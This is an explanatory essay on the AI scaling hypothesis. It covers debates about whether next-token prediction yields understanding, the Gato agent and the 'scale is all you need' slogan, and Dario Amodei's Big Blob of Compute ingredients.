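The conversion causes a worse problem for the top of the ladder. At 0.73 bits per byte, GPT-3 was already at about the 0.7 that Branwen gave for people, yet it plainly did not understand text as well as people do. Branwen missed this because he estimated the human level a second time, in a footnote, from a few scattered benchmarks. There he guessed that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person, which would put people at 0.86 nats per token. Reaching that level would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, by a calculation he called irresponsible. But 0.86 nats per token converts to about 0.36 bits per byte, which is half the 0.7 he gave for people on his ladder.

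### How well people predict text

One of the benchmarks behind the footnote was a human perplexity of 12, which Branwen called "highly extrapolated". Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the number to a study that had asked people to rate how human-like sentences sounded, fitted a curve to the ratings of small language models, and extended it far beyond those models. They rejected the number and ran their own tests.

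In the main test, 60 people worked through web text, guessing each next token, and got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 got 56% on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters scored higher than every player. Practice hardly helped, and seven people who played for around five hours scored between 26% and 32%. People came much closer to the models when the team counted only whole words, so unfamiliar tokens explain some of the gap. In a second test, which estimated people's perplexity from their betting odds, they again did worse than small models, although some players found the scoring confusing and many people are bad at stating odds.

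So the fourth premise is wrong to attribute good prediction to understanding. The people in these tests could write more coherently than GPT-2 but still predicted worse. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that predicting well requires accurate probabilities for every possible continuation, including rare names and facts that nobody could remember, whereas writing sensibly requires only one good continuation.

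Branwen's claim that a model would have to understand if it predicted as well as a person "for every string" still stands, but an average loss can't show that a model predicts that well. A model can beat people on average by knowing surnames and the standard phrases of web pages, and still do worse than them wherever the next word depends on reasoning. So the argument can no longer treat any point on the loss curve as the mark of human understanding.

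*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can predict the next token better than people do and still plan poorly. It attributes some such failures to next-token training itself rather than to the transformer.

### Branwen's own doubts

Branwen called the thesis "logically impeccable" but said that it had never struck him as convincing and felt like a magic trick. Computer scientists know many procedures that would solve every problem in theory. One of them, AIXI, is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, and it would need more computing power than the universe could hold. Branwen thought text prediction might be another such procedure.

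He listed several ways the argument could fail. The signal from logic and reasoning might be so faint that learning from it would take more text than exists. Models might need to be absurdly large to get past surface patterns. Abstraction might require a different architecture, in which case current models would level off at poor performance. Or the loss might keep falling while the model only absorbed more facts.

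He replied, "apparently, it would've worked fine." His evidence was GPT-3, which had learned some arithmetic and could pick up tasks from a prompt. That is a fair answer to anyone who thought prediction would never produce more than surface patterns, but a much weaker one to the worry that text would run out or curves would level off. GPT-3 could only show what happens at the losses it had reached, so it was still a guess whether the next reduction in loss would bring as much.

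### nostalgebraist's objection

The most careful criticism of that guess came from nostalgebraist, a blogger who ran a language-model bot on Tumblr and had upgraded it through four model sizes. The blogger, writing as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, split the enthusiasts' case into four premises and accepted three.

*The loss will keep falling.* More compute and data will lower it without any new ideas, so someone will do it. nost agreed.

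Prediction loss could fall to the built-in unpredictability of text, or it might stop earlier, at patterns too hard for the models to learn. Nost agreed that this could happen and said there was little evidence either way.

A model that captured every pattern in text would have most human abilities. It must be able to write an advanced mathematics textbook to predict one perfectly, and it must come up with the arguments of leading economists to predict a debate among them. nost accepted this too.

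The disputed premise was that falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter. The scaling curves are important if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the compute, but irrelevant if it takes 10^100 times, even though the first three premises are true. Most of what people mean by intelligence could depend on a final reduction in loss too small to measure.

Branwen's slogan that the last bits are deepest can also be used against his argument, because if it is true, the deepest abilities may be the last to appear.

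Enthusiasts believed the fourth premise mainly because they thought GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. The blogger nostalgebraist doubted that anyone had measured this properly. An experimenter testing whether a mouse can solve a maze puts food at the end to give it a reason to try. A prompt gives a language model no such incentive to answer correctly, because training rewards likely continuations, and a likely continuation may contain a mistake. A larger model may do better on a prompted test because it has the skill or because it is better at inferring what the tester wants. The blogger cited experiments by a writer called janus on translation from French. When GPT-3 failed without examples, it had often not attempted a translation, so the examples seem to have indicated which task to do rather than how to do it.

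On this view, the fair test is to train each model briefly on the task and then compare them. With prompting alone, GPT-3 scored about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, did after such training. So either GPT-3 could do far more than OpenAI had shown, or most of its extra size had been wasted. The draft originally said nobody knew which. In a November 2021 note, nost withdrew that claim after finding a paper in which a newer way of tuning prompts made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. But nost knew of no similar results for models as large as GPT-3.

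From long experience with the bot, nost thought that scale mainly removes noise. Training penalizes a model most for what it does worst, so extra capacity goes first into its weak spots, and every skill improves gradually. Larger models stay coherent for longer but then fail just as badly. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies, then is alive in the hospital wing, and the text then turns into a cheerful review.

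In the comments, janus, who was on the enthusiasts' side, argued that gradual gains in single predictions can produce sudden gains in whole tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about three times in 100,000. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. nost hadn't considered this and accepted it as a possible explanation for GPT-3's jump in arithmetic, but noted that it only applies where accuracy per step is moving through that range. Writing ordinary prose also takes many steps, and its quality had improved smoothly.

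Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, questioned the test with food in the maze because a model might have a skill that training on the task fails to bring out. nost conceded that any such test gives only a lower limit on a model's abilities, as a school exam does for a student's. Prompting can miss skills too. janus reported that GPT-3 sorted lists of five numbers correctly 28% of the time after a plain request, 50% after ten examples, and 76% when the request looked like code documentation and included no examples.

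The draft predicted that larger models would automate most routine language work and have a great impact, and this has held up well. It also predicted, wrongly, that they would not be smart in any way GPT-2 wasn't and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. Language models now do research-level mathematics and write complex software.

Within months, there was evidence against the claim that abilities almost never arrive suddenly. In the November note, nost reported early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, including two tasks on which performance jumped at around 100 billion parameters. A later commenter said that the performance of Google's PaLM models seemed to jump on about a quarter of the tasks.

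None of this settles the fourth premise as nost stated it. Models that reason well have generally had more training compute than GPT-3, but their developers have also trained them with reinforcement learning and taught them to work through a problem in writing before they answer. In the comments, nost had suggested that reasoning needs a "critic" that can reject a line of thought and start again, and doubted that a language model would develop one internally. Written reasoning lets a model do something similar. The forecast about reasoning failed, but that doesn't show how much of the gain came from lower prediction loss.

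### What loss predicts about abilities

Researchers have since tested the link directly, mostly on small models. The results look contradictory at first. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 snapshots of models in training and plotted each one's loss on general text against its loss on the right answers to test questions. Models trained on the same data fell close to a single curve, of the form

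test loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the floors for the two kinds of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. Size made almost no difference. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, moved the curve only slightly, whereas changing the training data moved it a lot. So a given loss means much the same thing in two models if they have read the same text, and may mean something else if they haven't. That is good evidence for Branwen's view that architecture mainly affects efficiency, at least among the designs people use.

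But a model can have low loss on the right answers and still be unable to do the task. One of the Mamba models in that study never beat random guessing on a set of hard science questions, although its loss on the right answers followed the curve as closely as on any other test. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also finds a single curve across different training methods and sizes, but its models were too weak to score on school mathematics or programming, so on those tasks it measures the probability they gave to the reference answers.

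Accuracy on individual tasks is much less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, which had fitted a curve to an average over many tasks. Only 18 of them (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the other 28, accuracy got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. On one question-answering test, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text changed which of two training collections looked better.

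Much of the disagreement comes from teams measuring different things. Earlier studies cited in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that averages over many tasks are more predictable than many single tasks, and that probabilities are often more reliable than right-or-wrong scores. The paper's own tests, on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, confirm that task results vary much more than loss does. Poorly chosen training settings also add noise. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues could not see a scaling law for small models when they tried four combinations of training settings at each size, but the law was accurate when they tried 256. They also adopt the working assumption that models with equal loss and the same training data have equal abilities, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance". That assumption does not answer Branwen's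 question about what a model with a loss of 1.24 would be able to do.

Even the rule about equal loss has exceptions. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes a very deep network that did better on tests than a standard design, even though the standard design had slightly lower training loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) followed models through further training on step-by-step reasoning. Models that started with lower loss usually ended up better, but in three of the five groups some of them ended up worse. This may matter more for the fourth premise than the scatter in individual tasks, because the reasoning abilities that most people failed to foresee also depend on training after the prediction stage.

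*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes part of the problem to averaging the loss, since two models can have the same average loss and get different words right. The paper's forecasting system uses the loss on each token, along with a model's test scores from early in training, to predict its later scores. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, 44% lower than that of the usual curves based on average loss. This is roughly what the pronoun example would suggest, because the one token that reveals whether a model has understood the sentence barely affects the average over all tokens. The system still needs a task's early scores, or to have learned from similar tasks, so it can't predict which abilities will first appear in a model a thousand times larger.

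## The slogan "scale is all you need" (2022)

The argument about scale moved from essays and blog comments into the newspapers in May 2022, after DeepMind presented a system called Gato. Gato was small for its time, and its results were mixed. People disagreed about what would happen if DeepMind kept making it larger.

### Gato

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes a single transformer trained on 604 tasks. The model had 1.2 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. It could play Atari games, caption photographs, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all using the same parameters.

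The team did this by turning everything into tokens. They handled text as a language model does and cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. They represented button presses as whole numbers and the position of a robot's joint as one of 1,024 levels. Gato learned to predict the next text or action token in the combined sequence. To play a game, it received part of a demonstration as a prompt, then the current screen, and produced an action. That action led to a new screen, which Gato used to produce the next one.

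Gato learned by imitation, not from reward. For the simulated tasks, the team first trained specialist agents with reinforcement learning and recorded their behavior, then trained Gato to copy the better recordings.

Gato reached at least half the specialist's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play scores zero. It matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari did so at 44, which suggested to the team that a larger Gato would do better. But Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training mix, so Gato may also have needed more training on Atari. In conversation, its replies were often superficial or wrong.

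The team compared versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. Given the same amount of training data, the larger ones did better. That comparison covers only three sizes, and only tasks that were in the training data. The tests on new tasks are better evidence of generality, and their results were uneven. The team held back four tasks, then trained the 364-million-parameter version further on some demonstrations of each. Earlier training on all the other data helped most on two of the tasks. On a third, a foraging game, earlier training on similar games alone worked just as well. On the fourth, Atari boxing, a network with no earlier training seemed to learn better than any of the others.

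The result with the robot arm was more encouraging. In all of Gato's training data, the arm stacked red blocks on blue ones. After further training that included 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded at the new task 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts.

Unlike GPT-3, Gato could not learn new tasks from a prompt. It could attend to only 1,024 tokens at a time, and a single image could take up more than a hundred of them. Reed and colleagues still expected that scaling up and refining the same approach would produce "a useful general-purpose agent", but they did not say that it would produce AGI.

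### De Freitas's thread

Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind who had overseen the Gato project, went further in a Twitter thread on 14 May 2022. He was replying to a column published the day before in The Next Web (2022), which argued that Gato was no step toward AGI. The column compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games, rather than one game that people can play in 600 ways. The Next Web reprinted the thread in full.

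The tweet began, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" and then listed what still needed work. Nearly every item corresponds to a limit that Reed and colleagues had reported in Gato.

| Item in the thread | Where Gato fell short |
|---|---|
| "bigger" | It had 1.2 billion parameters, because a larger model would have been too slow for the robot |
| "safer" | Developers had few tools for limiting the harm a generalist agent might do |
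| "compute efficient, faster at sampling" | It had to produce each action token by token while the robot was moving |
| "smarter memory" | It could sometimes see only a few moments of a game |
| "more modalities" | It took in images but learned to predict only text and actions |
| "INNOVATIVE DATA" | Nobody had a collection of control data as large as the web |
| "on/offline" | It copied fixed recordings and did not learn by trial and error |

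In the second tweet, de Freitas wrote that solving "these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI". He said this would take research, such as work on S4, a network design that handles very long sequences without the transformer's attention mechanism. "Philosophy about symbols", he said, was unnecessary. He regarded symbols as tools in the world, which large networks could create and use without trouble.

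De Freitas then said that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, "is right", without saying about what. Futurism took this as a reference to Sutskever's remark that some networks might already be "slightly conscious", but de Freitas could as easily have meant Sutskever's confidence in scale. Finally, he endorsed Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods that use more computation win in the long run. He called the lesson sweet and said he had learned it from Geoffrey Hinton a decade earlier.

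Only "bigger" in his list clearly refers to the kind of scale that appears in a scaling law. The other items are research problems, and most had no settled solution in 2022. The thread is therefore better read as a research agenda than as advice to buy more computers. He makes the strong claim that completing this agenda will be enough to produce AGI, but he is more cautious about architecture than Branwen, who assumes in his strong hypothesis that people have already found a design that scales.

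The weakness of this position is that "scaling challenge" can describe almost any improvement to a neural network. If AGI arrived after ten new inventions in memory and training, de Freitas could still credit scale. His claim does exclude the possibility that AGI requires researchers to build in a theory of symbols or of the human mind by hand.

Press coverage left out much of this. Cuthbertson (2022), in *‘The Game is Over’*, reported that Gato just needed scaling up to rival human intelligence, under a headline that attributed the view to DeepMind as a whole. But the article also quotes de Freitas, who replied "Far still" when asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. He also called safety "probably the biggest challenge we face".

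Later experience has supported the idea that scaling takes research. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, the machine-learning researcher Beren (2026) names five things that must work before extra size improves a model: the training objective, the data, the architecture, the optimizer that adjusts the parameters, and the computing infrastructure. A failure in any of them can stop the improvement. On this account, the smooth curves appeared only after researchers had fixed such failures.

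Data, the item de Freitas put in capitals, has turned out to be especially important. As Beren explains, a model that trains on random web pages learns celebrity gossip and the style of internet forums long before it learns any serious mathematics. With better data, a much smaller model can learn the useful skills. For skills that hardly appear on the web, AI companies now pay people to do the work and record their reasoning, or generate examples by computer. *RoboCat* (2023), DeepMind's follow-up to Gato, kept to about 1.2 billion parameters in most of its experiments, but the agent practised new tasks to produce more data for its next round of training.

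### Who said "scale is all you need"

De Freitas never used those words in the thread. The phrase adapts "Attention Is All You Need", the title of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. That title made a limited technical claim, that a translation network could rely on attention without recurrence. The slogan is broader because it doesn't specify what people should scale or what scale is enough for.

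The person most closely associated with the slogan in earnest was Ethan Caballero, a master's student at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. In a spring 2022 interview, The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, he said that an intern at Mila had made a shirt with the slogan and that he had posted a picture of it. A colleague then began selling the shirts, supposedly to pay for more scaling. Caballero said that Anthropic had bought more than ten, but according to a correction in the transcript, they were a gift that had not yet been sent.

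Caballero's views were more complicated than the slogan on the shirt. He thought AGI would require learning from vast amounts of video as well as text, which is why he put his median date for it at 2040. He thought even a model with 10^15 parameters, trained on all of YouTube, would not be enough, and imagined hundreds of such models competing in a simulated world to acquire "the rest of the capabilities". He also warned that some properties, such as how well people can understand and control a model, might improve with scale for a long time and then get worse.

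The computer scientist Alex Dimakis also used the slogan sincerely, three days after de Freitas's thread. The Next Web quotes him as forming the opinion that "maybe 'Scale is all you need', possibly even for general intelligence (?!)". He did claim, without a "maybe", that scale and existing methods alone could produce a machine able to pass a ten-minute Turing test, which is a much smaller goal than AGI.

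No prominent proponent appears to have stated the slogan without qualification. Critics have mostly used it to describe what other people believe. The column that quotes Dimakis calls it a "played-out battle-cry". *Position* (2026), which argues for systems of AI agents over single large models, attributes the view that "monolithic scaling is enough for AGI" to the Gato paper, although the sentence it quotes is only about an agent that can do many tasks. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) says nearly the whole industry believes that "more scale will produce the rest". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarizes the optimists' case more carefully, adding that models will also need enough data and help from tools, document retrieval and written reasoning.

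A survey from the time of the thread found that researchers overestimated their colleagues' support for the idea behind the slogan. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. It asked whether existing techniques, given the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field. Only 17% agreed, but on average the respondents had expected 47% to agree, the largest such gap in the survey. The sample was small and 73% of it came from universities, so it is weak evidence of opinion inside the companies that were building the largest models.

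### Marcus's labels and Shanahan's doubt

The best-known critic was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long argued that AI should combine neural networks with explicit symbols. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* (2022), his immediate reply to the thread, Marcus called de Freitas's view "Scaling-Uber-Alles". He admitted that the name was "not entirely fair", because de Freitas knew that making models bigger would not be enough. But a few paragraphs later he described the second tweet as a pure statement of Scaling-Uber-Alles.

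By the end of the year, Marcus was summarizing the thread as a claim that AI needed only more data, more efficiency and bigger servers, leaving out de Freitas's qualifications about memory and new modalities. He now used the term "scaling maximalism" and defined the hypothesis as the idea that AGI might arise from larger scale "without fundamental new innovation". Whether de Freitas believed this depends on what counts as fundamental, since he had asked for a new kind of memory, which might qualify.

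Marcus objected mainly that nothing in de Freitas's list, apart perhaps from memory, came from psychology, linguistics or philosophy. He thought the errors of current systems showed that this was a mistake. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had muddled the arrangement when given the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", and an earlier model had done better. Marcus, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson found similar mistakes when they tested DALL-E 2 further. Flamingo, a DeepMind model that could discuss pictures, gave answers that showed it had misunderstood them, and some of Gato's captions were plainly wrong. Models had grown from millions of parameters to as many as trillions, but Marcus saw the same kinds of failure that critics of neural networks had described in 1988. He called it "inductive folly" to assume that a method that had solved some problems would solve them all.

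Scott Alexander answered Marcus in June 2022 in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He pointed out that people had been predicting for about ten years that the improvement would stop, and it had continued. If GPT-2 could solve 20% of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 could solve 40%, he saw no reason why a later model should not reach 100%. Both men were extrapolating, Marcus from the kinds of error, which had stayed the same, and Alexander from their frequency, which was falling.

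Murray Shanahan, a senior scientist at DeepMind who had published examples of Flamingo's mistakes, was also doubtful. "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe," he wrote, in remarks quoted by The Decoder. But he saw very little in Gato to suggest that scale alone would lead to human-level generalization, and he was glad that DeepMind was "working in multiple directions". The tests on new tasks support him. Gato showed that one network could learn hundreds of skills, but there was only patchy evidence that those skills made the next one easier to learn.

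### Which of the failures remain

Several of the failures Marcus listed in 2022 are no longer general weaknesses of the best models. He wrote that no AI was remotely close to reasoning about an arbitrary problem and giving a coherent answer. Models now prove new theorems and write large programs, and image generators can put a red cube on a blue one. Alexander had bet that larger models would fix such errors. Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus* lists the posts "I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months" and, later, "Now I Really Won That AI Bet".

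Late in 2022, Marcus also pointed to a test of implied meaning. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the answer is "I wore gloves", a reader should understand "no". The best model scored 80.6%, and for most models size made little difference. Marcus suggested that a ceiling of about 80% on even one important task like this could mean "game over for scaling". Chatbots now routinely handle such exchanges. He warned of data and electricity shortages too, which remain constraints but have not stopped progress so far.

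Unreliability is the problem that has lasted longest. Current models still invent facts, misread some simple pictures, and can get a question wrong after answering a similar one correctly. In late 2025, Marcus wrote in *“Scale Is All You Need” Is Dead* that hallucinations, factual errors, reasoning, unusual cases and generalization were all still problems. He is right about hallucinations and factual errors. His complaint about reasoning is now much too broad, although models still reason less dependably than their best results suggest.

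Scale may not account for all of the improvement, since developers also added training on human feedback and long written reasoning, which Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) dates to 2022 and 2024 respectively. Beren observes that the industry has applied the word "scaling" in turn to parameters, compute, data, reinforcement learning and the time a model spends thinking. The record since 2022 therefore supports de Freitas's agenda better than it supports the slogan.

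De Freitas's dispute with Marcus about symbols is also not fully settled. A current model can write a program, run it and use the result. De Freitas could cite this as a large network using symbols as tools, while Marcus could answer that the program is the explicit symbolic component he said neural networks needed.

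## The Big Blob of Compute and its seven ingredients

The slogan of 2022 did not specify what to scale. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and is its chief executive, had done so several years earlier in an internal OpenAI document titled "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He listed seven things that determine how well an AI system learns, and argued that clever new methods matter very little compared with them.

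### What is known about the document

No published copy of the document seems to exist, so outsiders know it almost entirely from Amodei's recollections. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that he still had not made it public. He thought he probably should for historical reasons, but doubted that anyone would learn anything new from it. In 2026 he went through the seven items again for Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, and gave a somewhat different list.

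Amodei told Patel that he showed the document to only a few people, partly because he had been reading about Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and kept it secret. According to *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), a summary of Kevin Roose's book "The AGI Chronicles", Amodei has likened himself to Szilard and used to give every new Anthropic employee a history of the atomic bomb. In 2023 he conceded that the parallel might be a delusion of grandeur.

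The date of the document is uncertain. In 2026 Amodei said he had held the hypothesis since 2017, and that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, but he may have meant that its first results were circulating inside the company, since he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that he saw them in 2017. In 2023 he couldn't remember whether he had written the document just before or just after the paper that introduced the transformer, which appeared in June 2017. GPT-1 is a transformer, so if it existed when he was writing, the transformer paper did too. His recollections fit a date between mid-2017 and mid-2018.

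That whole range falls before GPT-2, Kaplan's measurements and Branwen's essay, but the exact date still affects how bold the document was. Amodei first noticed the effect of scale in speech recognition at Baidu, which he joined in late 2014, and then saw it again in robotics and in the video game Dota. GPT-1 showed that a language model could learn other tasks with a little further training, which he described to Patel as "halfway to everywhere". If he wrote the document before seeing GPT-1, he was predicting that language would behave like speech and games, rather than building on a first result in language.

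By its own account, OpenAI also recognized the importance of compute, realizing in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars' worth to build AGI. Amodei's document went further by naming what else was needed.

His accounts of how sure he was also vary. He told Fridman that he became convinced between 2014 and 2017, but told Patel in 2026 that when he first saw the scaling in 2019 he gave it about a 50% chance. Without the text, outsiders can't tell how much later events have sharpened his recollection.

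### Compute, data and training time

The first ingredient on the 2026 list is raw compute, which a developer can use for more parameters, more training, or both. With too little compute, a model is either small or undertrained, and learns only the common patterns in its data. At Baidu, Amodei added layers to a speech network and trained it for longer on more data, and it kept improving, although he told Fridman that he measured nothing precisely in those days.

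The second ingredient is the quantity of data. More data makes memorizing harder, as Branwen argued, and exposes the network to rarer patterns. An expression that occurs once in every hundred million words turns up about ten times in a billion words, roughly the amount of text Amodei remembers GPT-1 being trained on, and about ten thousand times in a trillion.

Amodei's tentative explanation of the scaling curves rests on this. Language, he suggested to Fridman, has a long tail of patterns, from frequent words through grammar to the structure of paragraphs, and each increase in scale captures a little more of the tail. A few simplifying assumptions turn the idea into a formula. Suppose that the k-th most common pattern occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), that a model learns a pattern after seeing it a fixed number of times, and that each unlearned pattern adds the same amount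 to the loss whenever it occurs. With D words of data, the model learns the K most common patterns, where K grows as D^(1/(1+a)). The loss above the floor comes from all the rarer ones and shrinks as K^(−a). Therefore

loss above the floor ∝ D^(−a/(1+a))

which is a power law, like the measured curves. Kaplan's exponent for data, 0.095, corresponds to a value for a of about 0.105. The frequency of patterns would then fall a little faster than 1/k, which is close to how the frequency of words falls with their rank. That is encouraging, but nobody has a list of the patterns to check it against, and Amodei called his own version "pure speculation". He had told Patel a year earlier that the smooth improvement with model size was especially hard to explain.

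The third ingredient is the quality of the data and, above all, its breadth. Amodei's example is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. He recalls that GPT-1 was trained on fan fiction, though the dataset was in fact BooksCorpus, about 7,000 unpublished books in genres such as fantasy and romance. Getting better at predicting that text did not help much with other kinds. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the much more varied web pages of WebText, and Amodei says the model began to generalize only then. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for instance, it continued the list by estimating the relationship between them. It did this badly, but it had never seen that list, and novels would have given it little practice with anything similar.

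The example doesn't isolate breadth, because GPT-2 was also more than ten times larger than GPT-1. A profile of Amodei by Big Technology (2025) describes GPT-2 as effectively the same model as GPT-1, only bigger, and so credits the improvement to size instead. The CoinRun experiments that Branwen cited are better evidence for breadth, because they varied the number of game levels the agent trained on.

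In the narrower sense, low-quality text is text that isn't worth learning from, the problem Beren described. Amodei complained to Fridman that much of the internet is repetitive or "search engine optimization drivel".

The fourth ingredient is training time. A model whose training stops early doesn't learn the rarer patterns, and one trained too many times on the same small dataset memorizes it. If the data never repeats, training for longer means training on more data, so this ingredient is the same as the second, the quantity of data.

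Compute also overlaps with the other ingredients, because compute and the number of tokens together determine how large the model can be. In his 2026 account, Amodei replaced model size, which he had listed in 2023, with training time. This makes little difference to the claim, because each list still fixes the same three quantities.

The proportions matter more, and Amodei's document doesn't seem to include them. A developer could have every ingredient on the list and still waste a good deal of compute. Amodei led the GPT-3 project, which used 50 to 60% of OpenAI's compute, according to Big Technology. Yet GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and Hoffmann's team later found that about 20 was best.

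Amodei later told Fridman that scaling is like a chemical reaction in which network size, training time and data are the reagents, and the reaction stops if one runs out. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, he said that developers with n times the compute should use √n times the data and a model √n times as large. A hundred times the compute would therefore mean ten times the data and ten times the parameters, as Hoffmann's team recommended.

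### An objective that can scale

The fifth ingredient is an objective function that, as Amodei put it, "can scale to the moon". Training improves only what the objective measures, so a larger model gains nothing from an objective that a small model can already satisfy. For example, a network trained only to tell cats from dogs runs out of useful corrections once it rarely makes a mistake, however many parameters it has.

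Predicting the next word is much harder to exhaust. To continue "two plus two equals", a model has to know the sum. Amodei's other example, in the 2023 interview with Patel, is a story in which Mary puts an object in a room and Chuck removes it without her seeing. To predict what Mary will say about it, the model has to keep track of what she believes as well as what is true. Branwen made the same argument from prediction to understanding, which Amodei uses to support one of his seven ingredients. The objective is also practical because the right answer is always the next word in the text, so nobody has to design a way to score the model. Reinforcement learning does require designing one, and Amodei expected that to slow progress.

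Amodei also saw how next-word prediction might fail. Writing good code may depend heavily on a few rare tokens that, like the pronoun in Branwen's example, barely affect the average loss. Training could then concentrate on more frequent tokens that matter less. Amodei told Patel that he would blame this problem if a much larger model in 2024 was no better and changing the architecture didn't help. He would then turn to reinforcement learning, which by 2026 he described as scaling in the same way as pretraining.

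### Normalization and conditioning

In 2026, Amodei grouped the last two items together as "things around normalization or conditioning". Both affect whether training works at all, because they keep the numbers inside the network stable so that the compute can flow smoothly.

To adjust a network, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the change to each parameter. It starts from the error at the output and works backward through the layers, multiplying the signal by some factor at each one. If the factor is 0.9 at each of 100 layers, the signal reaches the first layer at about 0.00003 (0.9^100) of its original strength. The early layers then hardly learn, a problem called the vanishing gradient. If the factor is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold. This exploding gradient changes the parameters so much that the loss can rise sharply.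 Recurrent networks have the same trouble over time, since the signal has to pass back through every word they have read.

Normalization helps keep these factors close to one. A common method subtracts the mean from a layer's outputs and divides the results by the outputs' standard deviation. The values 2, 4 and 6 become roughly −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do 200, 400 and 600. The next layer therefore receives numbers of a similar size, however large or small the numbers were earlier in the network.

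Conditioning concerns how evenly the loss responds to different parameters. For example, a loss of 50x² + 0.5y² is a hundred times more sensitive to x than to y. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter by its gradient multiplied by one shared step size. With a step size of 0.01, x reaches its best value in a single step, but y covers only 1% of the remaining distance each time and needs about 460 steps to get 99% of the way. A step size above 0.02 would speed up y but make x overshoot by more at every step. As an example of a remedy, Amodei gave Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient, so that x and y can move at similar speeds.

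These failures can look like limits of scale. Amodei told Fridman that models had sometimes seemed to level off because of numerical problems, then improved again once someone fixed them. He associates this part of the hypothesis with his colleague Ilya Sutskever's remark that the models "just want to learn". On this view, an engineer's job is mostly to remove obstacles to learning.

### What happened to architecture

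Each of the three interviews contains a different list. The one Amodei gave Fridman is shorter because he was answering a question about what scaling means, not reciting the document.

| Ingredient | Patel, 2023 | Fridman, 2024 | Patel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model size | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quantity of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of data | Yes | Only as a possible limit | Yes, with breadth |
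| Training time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Objective | Yes | No | Yes |
| Symmetries of the architecture | Yes | No, but a stall might call for a new architecture | No |
| Numerical conditioning | Yes | Only as a cause of past stalls | Yes, with normalization |

In 2023 Amodei remembered only that the seventh factor resembled conditioning. It may have been normalization. He also said there could as easily have been five factors or nine, so the number seven is not significant.

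The important difference is the item Amodei called symmetries. A network's architecture has a symmetry when it handles an input the same way after certain changes to it. A convolutional network looks for a pattern by applying the same small filter everywhere in an image, so once it learns to recognize a shape in one corner, it can recognize that shape in any other. If the filter has nine weights and the image has 10,000 positions, a separate filter for each position would require 90,000 weights, and the network would have to learn the same shape 10,000 times. Amodei said that an architecture without the right symmetries either doesn't work or is very inefficient.

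Amodei extended the point to memory. An LSTM applies the same rule at every moment, which is a symmetry in time, but it gradually loses information from the distant past, and more compute does not fix this. The transformer avoids this problem. Patel had asked whether the "blob of compute" idea underrated the transformer, since scaling up LSTMs would not have produced Claude 2. Amodei replied that his list more or less covered transformers. He largely agreed when Patel suggested that such inventions remove artificial hindrances rather than add power.

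This makes architecture a condition of the hypothesis, much as Branwen required a scalable architecture. Architecture also matters more here than in Hestness's results, where it hardly affected the steepness of the curves. Amodei thought an LSTM would have a different slope and only "might" get there.

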